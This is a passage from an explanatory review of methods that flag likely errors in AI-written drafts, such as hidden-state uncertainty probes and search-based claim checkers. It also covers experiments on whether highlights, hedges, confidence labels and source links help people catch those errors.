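1. Qwen3-14B answers each of about 20,000 requests once, always choosing the most probable token, and then 20 more times with some randomness.
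2. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the first answer into claims and marks where each one appears.
3. For every claim, Claude judges whether each of the other 20 answers supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. The claim's uncertainty u is the number of contradictions divided by the number of answers that took a position.
5. The probe learns to predict u from the hidden states of the first answer alone.

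If two answers supported the 62% figure, 14 contradicted it and four left it out, u would be 14/16, or about 0.88. This method ignores omissions, unlike the one that Bouchard and colleagues favour.

The probe uses three of the model's 40 layers, a little past the middle, where the signal was clearest. It has 32 slots, each of which can pick out and score one passage, so it can score two claims that share words. It then runs a second time with its first estimates as extra input. Running the probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write. Most of the time and money goes into preparing the probe beforehand, because every model needs its own. Producing the training data for one model took about 40 hours of graphics-processor time and $1,000 in requests to Claude, and training the probe took another three to nine hours.

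SpanUQ's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.94 across five models, higher than any other method's. These scores measure how well the probe predicts disagreement between answers, which isn't the same as error. For a more direct test, five people checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. The table shows the results when each method flags the 20% of claims it rates most doubtful. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

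| Method | Error rate among unflagged claims | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 55% |
| Simpler probe, told where each claim is | 12.8% | 45% |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 35% |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement across ten answers) | 16.1% | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 28% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% |

SpanUQ still ranks first, and about half of its flags were right. The comparison puts the three methods ranked just above random choice at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave every claim in an answer the same score. A tool that scored claims separately, as Bouchard and colleagues did, would probably make better use of repeated answers than SelfCheckGPT did here.

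Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to ordinary users. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one open model could check text from another almost as well, with AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A writing tool could therefore check a closed model's finished draft by running it through an open model with a probe. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the information needed to detect a large model's mistakes.

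### When a model repeats the same falsehood

Of the 2,000 claims, people judged 8.6% of those with u below 0.5 to be false, even though most of the repeated answers that took a position agreed with the first. These false claims, about 147 in total, made up roughly 40% of all the errors in the sample. Zhang and colleagues call them confident hallucinations and say that the model makes the same false claim in every answer.

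That description is a little too strong, since a claim with u just below 0.5 has almost as many contradictions as supporting answers. But even claims with u below 0.2 were false 5.8% of the time, and these errors made up about a quarter of the total.

The error about the lighthouse's designer would be in this group. The model has learned the wrong name from many pages, so it gives James Orme every time, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence. Asking 100 times instead of ten wouldn't expose the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for errors that change from one answer to the next, which they call confabulations, and not for mistakes learned from training data.

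Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that its written answers don't show. That is possible, but SpanUQ was trained on labels that mark a repeated falsehood as certain, so it is unlikely to flag one. The probes trained by Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem because their labels came from web searches. Neither study compared the two kinds of label on repeated falsehoods.

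SpanUQ can also assign high uncertainty to true claims. Of the claims with u of at least 0.5, 22% were true. The researchers examined 45 of these true claims and found that the answers did conflict in 40, so the score correctly reflected the model's uncertainty even though the claims were true.

### Checking each claim against sources

A search can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, provided the right answer can be found. The software first rewrites the draft as claims that make sense on their own, so "James Orme designed it" becomes "James Orme designed the lighthouse at Gull Point". It then looks for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports that claim. This method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the draft, and it works equally well on text written by a person.

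FActScore, released in 2023, established the method of checking claims against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. SAFE searches the web for each claim, and VeriScore first leaves out opinions and other statements that can't be checked. VeriFastScore is faster because it gathers evidence sentence by sentence and judges all the claims together. FaStFact reads longer extracts because a search snippet may not contain enough evidence, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

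In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared their own program with several of these on two sets of long answers. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each program wrongly accepted (100% minus recall).

| Method | Searches per text | Accepted, VeriFastScore test | Accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
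| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Even the best programs accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. EAVer accepted slightly more of them than VeriFastScore on the first test, but it had the best combined score of the search-based programs on both tests, where the score also penalises false alarms. EAVer also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on that score despite being built on a much smaller model, so the searches evidently help.

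EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same subject and searches only if its confidence in at least one of them is less than high. The three claims about Gull Point would form one group, and the odd statistic would probably trigger a search for all of them. But skipping searches brings back some of the risk from confident errors. If a sentence mentioned only the designer, EAVer might be confident enough to accept the false name without searching.

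### When the web is wrong or silent

Searching may not correct the designer's name either. If the first results are the travel site and pages that copied it, the checker will find several sources that agree but aren't independent. The search would have to find a better source, such as the lighthouse authority's archive, and the checker would have to give it more weight than the copies.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that checking a citation only shows whether the source supports the claim, which may still be false. Its checker searches for further evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown.

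The 62% figure should be labelled "unknown", because no page gives the share of foreign visitors. A tool has to decide whether to flag claims when it finds no evidence about them. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that choice on medical answers that clinicians had checked for errors. The study used GPT-5.4 as the judge and gave it passages from a library of 30 million.

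When the system flagged only claims that the evidence refuted, it caught 26% of the errors, and 56% of its flags were right. When it also flagged claims with conflicting evidence or no evidence, it caught 56% of the errors, but only 47% of its flags were right. Flagging only refuted claims caught 81% of the errors in a set of scientific claims for which the library held about 90% of the relevant passages.

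Replacing one search program with the best of the four tested cut the share of claims with no evidence from 26% to 8%, but raised recall only from 20% to 26%. Most of the drop in claims with no evidence was matched by a rise in claims that the judge called supported. A passage can be on the right subject without settling the question. For example, the search may match a claim about taking 400 mg of ibuprofen with a passage that gives doses per kilogram of body weight. The judge can also misread a passage or rely on a weak study. Larger models, longer reasoning and access to authoritative websites did not solve these problems.

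The human labels behind such tests can be wrong too. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on claims with known correct labels, taken from AI-written research reports. Working without help, the specialists got 60.8% right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from software that disagreed with the existing labels. Small differences between checkers' scores may therefore mean little.

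### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms if most of the draft is correct. Suppose a post has 40 claims, four of them wrong, and the tool flags 75% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, which is slightly better than the strongest probe in the study by Obeso and colleagues. On average, it would flag three wrong claims and about four correct ones.

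- The tool flags 75% of the four wrong claims, which is 3.
- It also flags 10% of the 36 correct claims, which is 3.6 on average.
- In total it flags about 6.6 claims, and 3/6.6, or 45%, of them are really wrong.
- One wrong claim stays unmarked, among about 33 unmarked claims.

This is an average, and the number of missed errors will vary from post to post. If the tool's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all four errors is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

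For a draft with w wrong claims and c correct ones, the share of flags that are right is

recall × w / (recall × w + false alarm rate × c)

The share of flags that are right falls as drafts improve. If only one of the 40 claims is wrong, the same tool flags 0.75 wrong claims and 3.9 correct ones on average, so only about 16% of its flags are right. A writer who switches to a more accurate model may find the flags less useful, even though the tool is as good as before.

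The result was more extreme on Huang and colleagues' full set of 540 medical answers. When the system flagged every claim that the evidence did not support, it caught 45% of the errors clinicians had marked, but judging by its reported scores, only about 3% of its flags were right. The true share of correct flags may be somewhat higher, since clinicians can miss errors too.

A stricter cut-off can reduce false alarms. If the tool for the 40-claim post kept its 75% recall with a false alarm rate of 2%, about 81% of its flags would mark real errors. In practice, a stricter cut-off also lowers recall, so the tool would probably miss more than one of the four errors.

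## Does highlighting doubtful passages help people catch errors?

Even a tool that flags most of the wrong claims in a post prevents no errors unless somebody notices the marks, checks the claims and corrects them. Researchers have studied this step by colouring words or phrases in AI answers and recording what people did next. In one experiment the marks doubled the share of right decisions, but in others they made no clear difference or discouraged checking. None of the experiments asked people to edit a whole blog post or script, so the results may not apply to that kind of work.

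### Marks that coincide with the errors

The most encouraging result comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which participants imagined running a delivery service and chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

In a first experiment with 90 people, the AI search tool tended to make an error on the last pair of cars, giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the people using the tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong comparison tried to check it with another query. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable, so the misled users probably didn't realize anything was wrong.

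The second experiment tested colour highlighting on 120 people in three groups. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and the third also saw the other measurements in green. On the final task, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the group shown only red and 58% of the group shown both colours. Both improvements are too large to attribute to chance, but choosing between two cars at random would be right 50% of the time.

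Most of the improvement came from people making a second query. In the groups with marks, 31 people began the final task by asking for a direct comparison, and 15 of them followed up with a useful second query. Only 5 of 24 had done so on the previous task, where the answer was right. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 followed up on either task. So the marks prompted extra checking mostly where it was needed, but about half of the people who saw them still didn't check.

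The set-up was unusually favourable to the marks. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the final task, so wrong figures tended to appear with low confidence and right ones with high confidence. Token probabilities in an ordinary draft separate right from wrong much less clearly. A second query also drew on the true figures, whereas a person who asks an ordinary chatbot again may get the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to accurate marks, but it doesn't show that marks on real drafts are accurate enough to help.

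### Marks as they usually are

Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty marks without ensuring that the marks were accurate. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to answer each question yes or no, and could first open links in the GPT-4o-mini answer or search the web.

One group saw the answers without any marks. The second saw words shaded red, with less probable words shaded darker. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into reasoning steps and gave each step its own uncertainty score. The fourth saw a single score for the whole answer.

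The marks did not improve accuracy. People were right 66% of the time without marks and 65% with marks on either words or steps.

Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often (73% compared with 67%). They accepted more of its right answers (89% instead of 83%) but also more of its wrong ones (57% instead of 52%), so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that highlighting some words reassures readers about the text nearby. If two words in a paragraph are dark red, a reader may take the paler words around them as confirmed, even though the software has only measured how predictable those words were.

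Marks on reasoning steps didn't raise agreement, but they did reduce outside checking. People searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%. They also opened fewer links, though the direction of that change is more trustworthy than any particular click rate because the paper's figures conflict. In the text, people with step marks clicked links on 11.8% of questions when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, but in the table those rates are 20.2% and 36.6%. The table also includes a range for the group without marks that goes above 100%, which is impossible for a share of questions.

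Some people seem to have used the diagram in place of a check. One participant skipped verification because the tool appeared to "summarize all key information". The model had written both the argument and the scores, though a tidy breakdown like this can look like the result of an investigation.

Two features of the study probably limited how much the marks could help. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and many said they checked answers anyway because they knew that chatbots make mistakes. The questions were also so hard that checking often failed. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right. Checking a simple fact for a blog post, such as an opening time, would be easier.

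### The cost of rejecting correct answers

An experiment that counts only the errors people avoid can overstate how much highlighting helps. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also counted the good advice people rejected. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question without help, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They couldn't consult outside sources, and the researchers supplied right and wrong advice on the logic questions equally often.

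About a quarter of the participants saw advice with words in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Response to the advice | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 44% | 62% |
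| Accepted it when it was right | 66% | 52% |

The marks clearly helped people resist bad advice. People also accepted good advice less often. That drop could be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the gain, so it would be unwise to ignore it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If q is the share of advice that is wrong, the marks change the share of right decisions by

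0.18q − 0.14(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is more than about 44%. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, the same behaviour would lower the share of correct decisions from about 64% to 53%. This is a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate model, but most factual drafts are right far more often than the advice in this experiment.

The marks may have worked partly by slowing people down. People who saw them spent longer on the advice. Another group saw no marks, but their advice left out the final answer, so they had to work it out from the explanation. This group rejected wrong advice 63% of the time, almost the same as the group with marks, which suggests that the marks didn't need to point at the faulty step to have an effect.

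The bean-counting task gave less encouraging results. Marks did not significantly help people resist bad estimates, and they cut the share who fully adopted a good one from 47% to 30%. People who saw the marks also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, these people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so feeling more confident after reading marked text is poor evidence that the errors are gone.

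A writer who deletes a correct date because it is highlighted in red makes the same kind of mistake as someone who rejects good advice. Looking the date up avoids this mistake but takes time.

### Marking what people are likely to change

The experiments above based their marks on how sure the model was, but an editor wants to know what needs changing. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used computer code to compare marks based on the model's certainty with marks meant to show what needs changing. Code suits this test because a program either works or doesn't.

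Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of AI-written code, with up to ten minutes per piece. One piece had no marks, one had marks on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one had marks on tokens that people were likely to edit. To choose the tokens for the third piece, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers to correct the same code, and marked any token that at least four out of six had changed. They kept the amount of marked text about the same for both methods.

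The two methods marked very different parts of the code. In one task, the code added an extra "0" to every result. The edit marks highlighted only that "0", while the probability marks highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return". As with the date of the lighthouse, a low probability there often means only that several continuations would be acceptable.

| Result | No marks | Low-probability marks | Likely-edit marks |
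|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were clearly faster with edit marks than with probability marks. With only 30 people, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

Without marks, programmers kept 54% of the tokens that people were likely to edit. With those tokens marked, they kept 35%. Marking low-probability tokens had almost no effect. Programmers kept 77% of them without marks and 74% with marks, so they evidently didn't change code just because it was coloured. Several complained about the probability marks, and one said there were so many that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

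Marking some passages could lead people to neglect the rest, but the edit marks tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues seem to have increased corrections where they appeared without reducing them elsewhere. Programmers with edit marks kept 87% of the unmarked tokens. Those without any marks kept 79% of all tokens, but this figure includes the faulty passages. The reported averages imply that they also kept about 87% of the code outside those passages.

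One result hinted at the opposite. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but it left a rarer fault that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit marks on that task stopped there, a similar share to the other groups. They handed in their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those who made the same mistake without marks. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance.

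Edit marks would be harder to produce for a new article, because nobody has corrected it yet. A publisher could train software on its editors' past changes, and the researchers suggest something similar for code. But editors change clumsy phrases as well as false claims, so the software would have to learn the difference. Even then, a mark wouldn't explain what is wrong. One programmer said of the marked code, "I do not know if I need to delete it or add something".

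### Trust and ease are different from errors caught

Some studies ask people what they think of uncertainty marks instead of counting the errors they catch. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 IBM employees AI answers next to a reliable source. Participants rated six designs. These coloured all the text, coloured only the doubtful parts or added numerical scores, either word by word or phrase by phrase. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green.

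That design also raised trust in the system, from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. Trust rose even though about half of the first answer was wrong, perhaps because people reasonably trust a system more when it flags its mistakes. Those who had already noticed that the answer was poor tended to trust the system more after seeing the marks, while the few who had thought it accurate trusted it less. Everyone saw the unmarked version first, so the order may explain some of the change.

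The ratings for ease of checking were less consistent. In the first experiment, colouring every phrase made checking seem easier (4.7 compared with 4.3). In the second, phrase colouring had a small advantage that could have been chance. Colouring every word seemed to help in the first experiment and hinder in the second. The researchers point out that the answers in the second experiment had more marked words, 17 in one and 39 in the other, than the 10 in the first. A design that works on a short answer may therefore be tiring in a long article.

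None of this shows whether people found more errors. The researchers also created the scores for the study, by hand in the first experiment and by comparison with a correct version in the second. A real tool has no correct version to compare with. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment that includes uncertainty highlighting, also measures trust.

Highlights meant to show support can also mislead. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model marks the facts from the user's question that its answer relies on, and warns that these marks may fool people into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated each mark. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of the marks in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it gave high ratings to 73% of the marks in wrong answers, so fading out the low-rated marks would still leave most of a wrong answer looking well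 supported.

### Hiding doubtful text

A tool could remove doubtful passages instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 148 people, who played the role of a journalist writing biographies. Each person read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. After reading each biography, they judged whether a statement about its subject was true, and they could open a Wikipedia page to check.

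People had already labelled every fact in the biographies as right or wrong, so the marks were as accurate as those labels. The version that removed wrong facts showed "[..]" in their place. The vague version made precise claims looser, so "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version of the biography | Right judgements | Opened the source | Trust, out of 5 |
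|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 58% | 3.2 |
| Wrong facts marked | 66% | 37% | 3.2 |
| Right facts marked | 78% | 60% | 3.3 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.9 |

Removing wrong facts or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than marking them. The other differences could be due to chance, both in judgements and in how often people opened the source. That includes the gap in judgements between marked and unmarked text, so the experiment doesn't prove that marks made people's judgements worse. But the marks produced no visible benefit, even though anyone who treated the marked facts as false and the rest as true would have got nearly every judgement right.

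Hiding had an advantage in this comparison because it removed the false statements from the text. It would work less well with an ordinary detector. In the 40-claim post from the previous section, hiding every flagged claim would remove about three errors and three or four true details. One error would remain in clean text, which readers in the experiment trusted more.

Making claims vague has its own problems. The researchers had a model rewrite the wrong facts, then reviewed and corrected the results by hand. Without that review, a vague claim that places the architect in "another country in the 1950s" can still be false, for example if the architect never left home. A writer who receives only the vague version may also not realise there is an exact date to look up, even if a single search would find it.

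### Why the results disagree

A simple model helps to explain how marks can work well in one experiment and fail in another. For a writer checking a draft, let

share of errors caught = k[rc + (1 − r)u]

- r is recall, the share of errors that the tool flags.
- c is the chance that the writer checks a flagged error.
- u is the chance that the writer checks an unflagged error.
- k is the chance that a check succeeds, meaning that the writer finds the truth and corrects the text.

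The values below are hypothetical. Suppose that checks succeed 80% of the time (k = 0.8) and that a writer without flags checks 30% of the errors. The writer then catches 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of the errors.

Now a tool adds flags. The writer checks 70% of the flagged errors, but pays less attention to everything else, so u falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If the tool flags 75% of the errors, then out of every 100 errors:

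- It flags 75, and the writer checks 52.5 of them.
- It misses 25, and the writer checks 2.5 of them.
- The writer checks 55 errors in total and corrects 80% of those, which is 44.

If the tool flags only 30% of the errors, the writer checks 21 flagged errors and 7 unflagged ones, and corrects about 22. That is slightly fewer than with no flags, even though the writer responds to the flags in the same way.

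The point at which flags start to help can be worked out exactly. If u₀ is the chance of checking an error before the tool adds flags, and u₁ is the chance of checking an unflagged error afterwards, recall must be above

(u₀ − u₁)/(c − u₁)

With the values above, this is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If checks succeed equally often with and without flags, the success rate k cancels out, so it affects how many errors the writer catches but not whether flags help.

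In the previous section's comparison of detection methods, every method except the probes had recall close to that one-third line. The better probe reached 55%. The next table shows how much the share of errors caught depends on whether the writer keeps checking unflagged text. Without flags, that share is 24%.

| Recall | u stays at 0.3 | u falls to 0.2 | u falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 28% | 22% |
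| 55% | 42% | 38% | 34% |
| 75% | 48% | 46% | 44% |

Even a weak highlighting tool helps if the writer keeps checking the rest of the draft as before. The experiments don't settle how often writers do this. Marks on reasoning steps reduced checking outside the marks, while edit marks on code apparently did not reduce corrections elsewhere.

The sentence about Gull Point shows how marks could draw attention away from an error. Marks based on token probabilities might cover "1884", which is right, and "62%", which the model made up, but not "James Orme", the wrong designer. A writer could confirm the date, delete the statistic and feel that the sentence has been checked. Without marks, the same writer might have looked up the lighthouse and found the right name.

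False alarms don't appear in the formula, but they can lower c. If repeated false alarms lead a writer to check only 40% of flagged errors, a writer using a tool with 75% recall catches 26% of all errors when u is 0.1, barely more than without flags. This is a good reason to limit the number of flags, for example by using a ranked list of checks.

The formula fits some of the experiments fairly well. In the car study, the model's errors tended to come with low confidence and a second query usually gave the right answer, so both r and k were high. In the medical study, the model was often confident when it was wrong, and checks often failed. If k were 0.3, even the tool with 75% recall would raise the share of errors caught only from 9% to about 17%, which would be hard to detect with 48 people in each group. The formula fits the study of law school questions less well because participants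 could only accept or reject the advice, not check it.

The biographies fit the formula least well. Recall was close to 100%, so the formula predicts a clear benefit from marks unless they made people less likely to check the errors or act on them. Do and Geyer found that fewer people opened the source when the wrong facts were marked (37% compared with 58%). If that drop is real, people may have thought the marks made checking unnecessary, but they did not rely on the marks enough to reject the false statements.

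## Do worded hedges, confidence labels and source links help?

A writing tool can express doubt without marking particular words, by beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but", showing a confidence score beneath it, or adding links to sources. Studies of these signals measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people trust the tool less, agree with it less often, check more, or are helped to reach the right answer.

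Doubting or checking a chatbot's answer doesn't guarantee that an error stays out of a blog post. A writer can distrust a chatbot and still copy its date, or search the web carefully and find the same wrong date. Nearly all the experiments reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people had doubted it first.

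### Hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 404 people were given eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Most also saw an answer to each question, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. Some of them saw only answers without hedges. For the others, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The table shows the study's estimates for each group.

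| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 81% | 64% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

(For the group without AI answers, "agreed" means that a person's answer happened to match the one the AI gave other people.)

When the AI used first-person hedges, people agreed with it less and answered correctly more often, and both effects were statistically significant. The results for impersonal hedges were in the same direction but could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as any other group, partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

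The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges must therefore have worked by making people more careful. They would presumably help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

First-person hedges reduced overreliance but didn't end it. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answers were right 65% of the time, and people given plain AI answers only 33%. When the wrong answer began with a first-person hedge, people were right 52% of the time, still less often than those without AI. People in the hedging group were also right 44% of the time when the wrong answer had no hedge, perhaps because the frequent hedges made them wary of the whole system.

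Hedges also put people off some right answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of right decisions from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. With q again as the share of AI answers that are wrong, a hedge changes the share of right decisions by about

0.084q − 0.030(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is more than about 26%. For impersonal hedges, which caused a larger drop when the AI was right (from 95% to 83%), the break-even point is about 44%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a tool should hedge only claims with a substantial chance of being wrong.

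Hedges had a modest effect on checking. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Seeing an AI answer at all had a far larger effect. In the group without AI, 93% of answers involved a web search, compared with 19% in the group with plain AI answers.

The effect of hedges on trust depended on their wording. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for answers without hedges), while impersonal hedges made no clear difference. A company might prefer the impersonal version even though the evidence that it prevents mistakes is weaker. Most people who saw hedges took them to mean that the system had trouble with the question, but a few were more cynical, including one who thought the purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

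A hedge on a yes-or-no answer clearly applies to the answer's one claim, but a sentence in a draft may contain several. If a tool put "I'm not sure, but" in front of the sentence about the Gull Point lighthouse, the hedge would cast the same doubt on the correct date as on the false name and statistic. A blogger might also delete the hedge because it sounds weak, leaving the false claims in the post without any warning.

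### Standing notices

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. As an error flag, this notice has 100% recall and a 100% false alarm rate, because it applies to every claim. It can remind people that errors exist but can't help them decide what to check.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, adding the usual warning to ChatGPT's diagnostic advice made no significant difference to how medical students used the advice. In another, an intervention that focused on the source of the information made people more sceptical of AI in general, but the specific false claims they read influenced them about as much as before.

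Repetition may be part of the problem. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that the same disclaimer often appears on many types of answer. It also suggests that people may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, in which case the notice could increase trust in a wrong answer. This could plausibly explain the weak results, but it needs a direct test.

Describing where a system tends to fail looks more useful than giving a general warning. In work that Blanchard and colleagues cite, such descriptions helped people in three fields find errors and rely on AI more appropriately. A writing tool might carry a note that the model often invents quotations from local officials. A blogger could then phone the official, whereas a general warning gives no reason to check the quotation first.

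Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a notice gives an organisation much legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### What people think "confidence" means

A confidence score is more specific than a notice, provided that people know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Suppose "85% confident" appears under a paragraph with 20 claims. Their interpretations would lead to four different readings:

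- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- About 85% of the answer is right, so about three of the 20 claims are wrong.
- About 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous, because it makes further checking seem unnecessary. One person said of a very confident answer, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others more sensibly used the score to decide how much research to do themselves.

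Most of the eight preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, though an exact-looking number can still be inaccurate. Some of the group objected that a percentage was vague unless the tool explained how it had calculated it. Many also wanted sources so they could judge the answer for themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time but not always. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. Just over half said they checked because they wanted to be accurate before passing information on to others, which is close to a blogger's situation.

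### What labels and percentages change

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, source icons, source icons plus confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

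People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence mark, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low scored 3.62. The marks therefore shifted ratings about as much as correctness did. They appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so in this experiment the shift didn't help people judge accuracy. Accurate marks might help, but the effect would probably still be small.

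The type of indicator made little difference either. Answers with simple confidence labels got the highest initial trust and those with percentages the lowest, even though the interviewees preferred percentages. The gap was very small, and results with an indicator often didn't differ from results without one. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse here, since many of the answers were wrong.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, any effect of the type of indicator on trust disappeared, and correctness became by far the strongest influence. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. People who know whether an answer is right no longer need a label. A blogger doesn't have that information while drafting, so the small effects measured before participants were told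 are the relevant ones.

Trust fell further on average after high-confidence marks than after low-confidence ones (0.57 points versus 0.41). The researchers conclude that cautious labels may be safer, because a mistake marked high-confidence breaks an expectation that the label created. One interviewee said of that situation, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

The experiment was large and its participants were chosen to resemble the American population, but it measured only their impressions. Participants couldn't click on anything and didn't have to answer the question themselves, so the experiment can't show whether labels lead people to check more or accept fewer false statements.

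### Whether people open the links

Unlike a label, a link gives the reader something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which shares three researchers with the study of hedges, tested links on 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong without help. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

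| Result | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Links without an explanation helped people whether the AI was right or wrong. Explanations mainly made people agree with the AI, so they helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Links and explanations both made people more confident in their final answers, even on questions where the AI had misled them.

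Adding an explanation to the links raised the share of correct decisions by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. If a model is right nine times in ten, the explanation would increase the total number of correct decisions but also let more of the model's mistakes through. A test that reports only overall accuracy could therefore mislead a publisher whose main concern is false claims.

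Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one at every opportunity. People opened links for about a quarter of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

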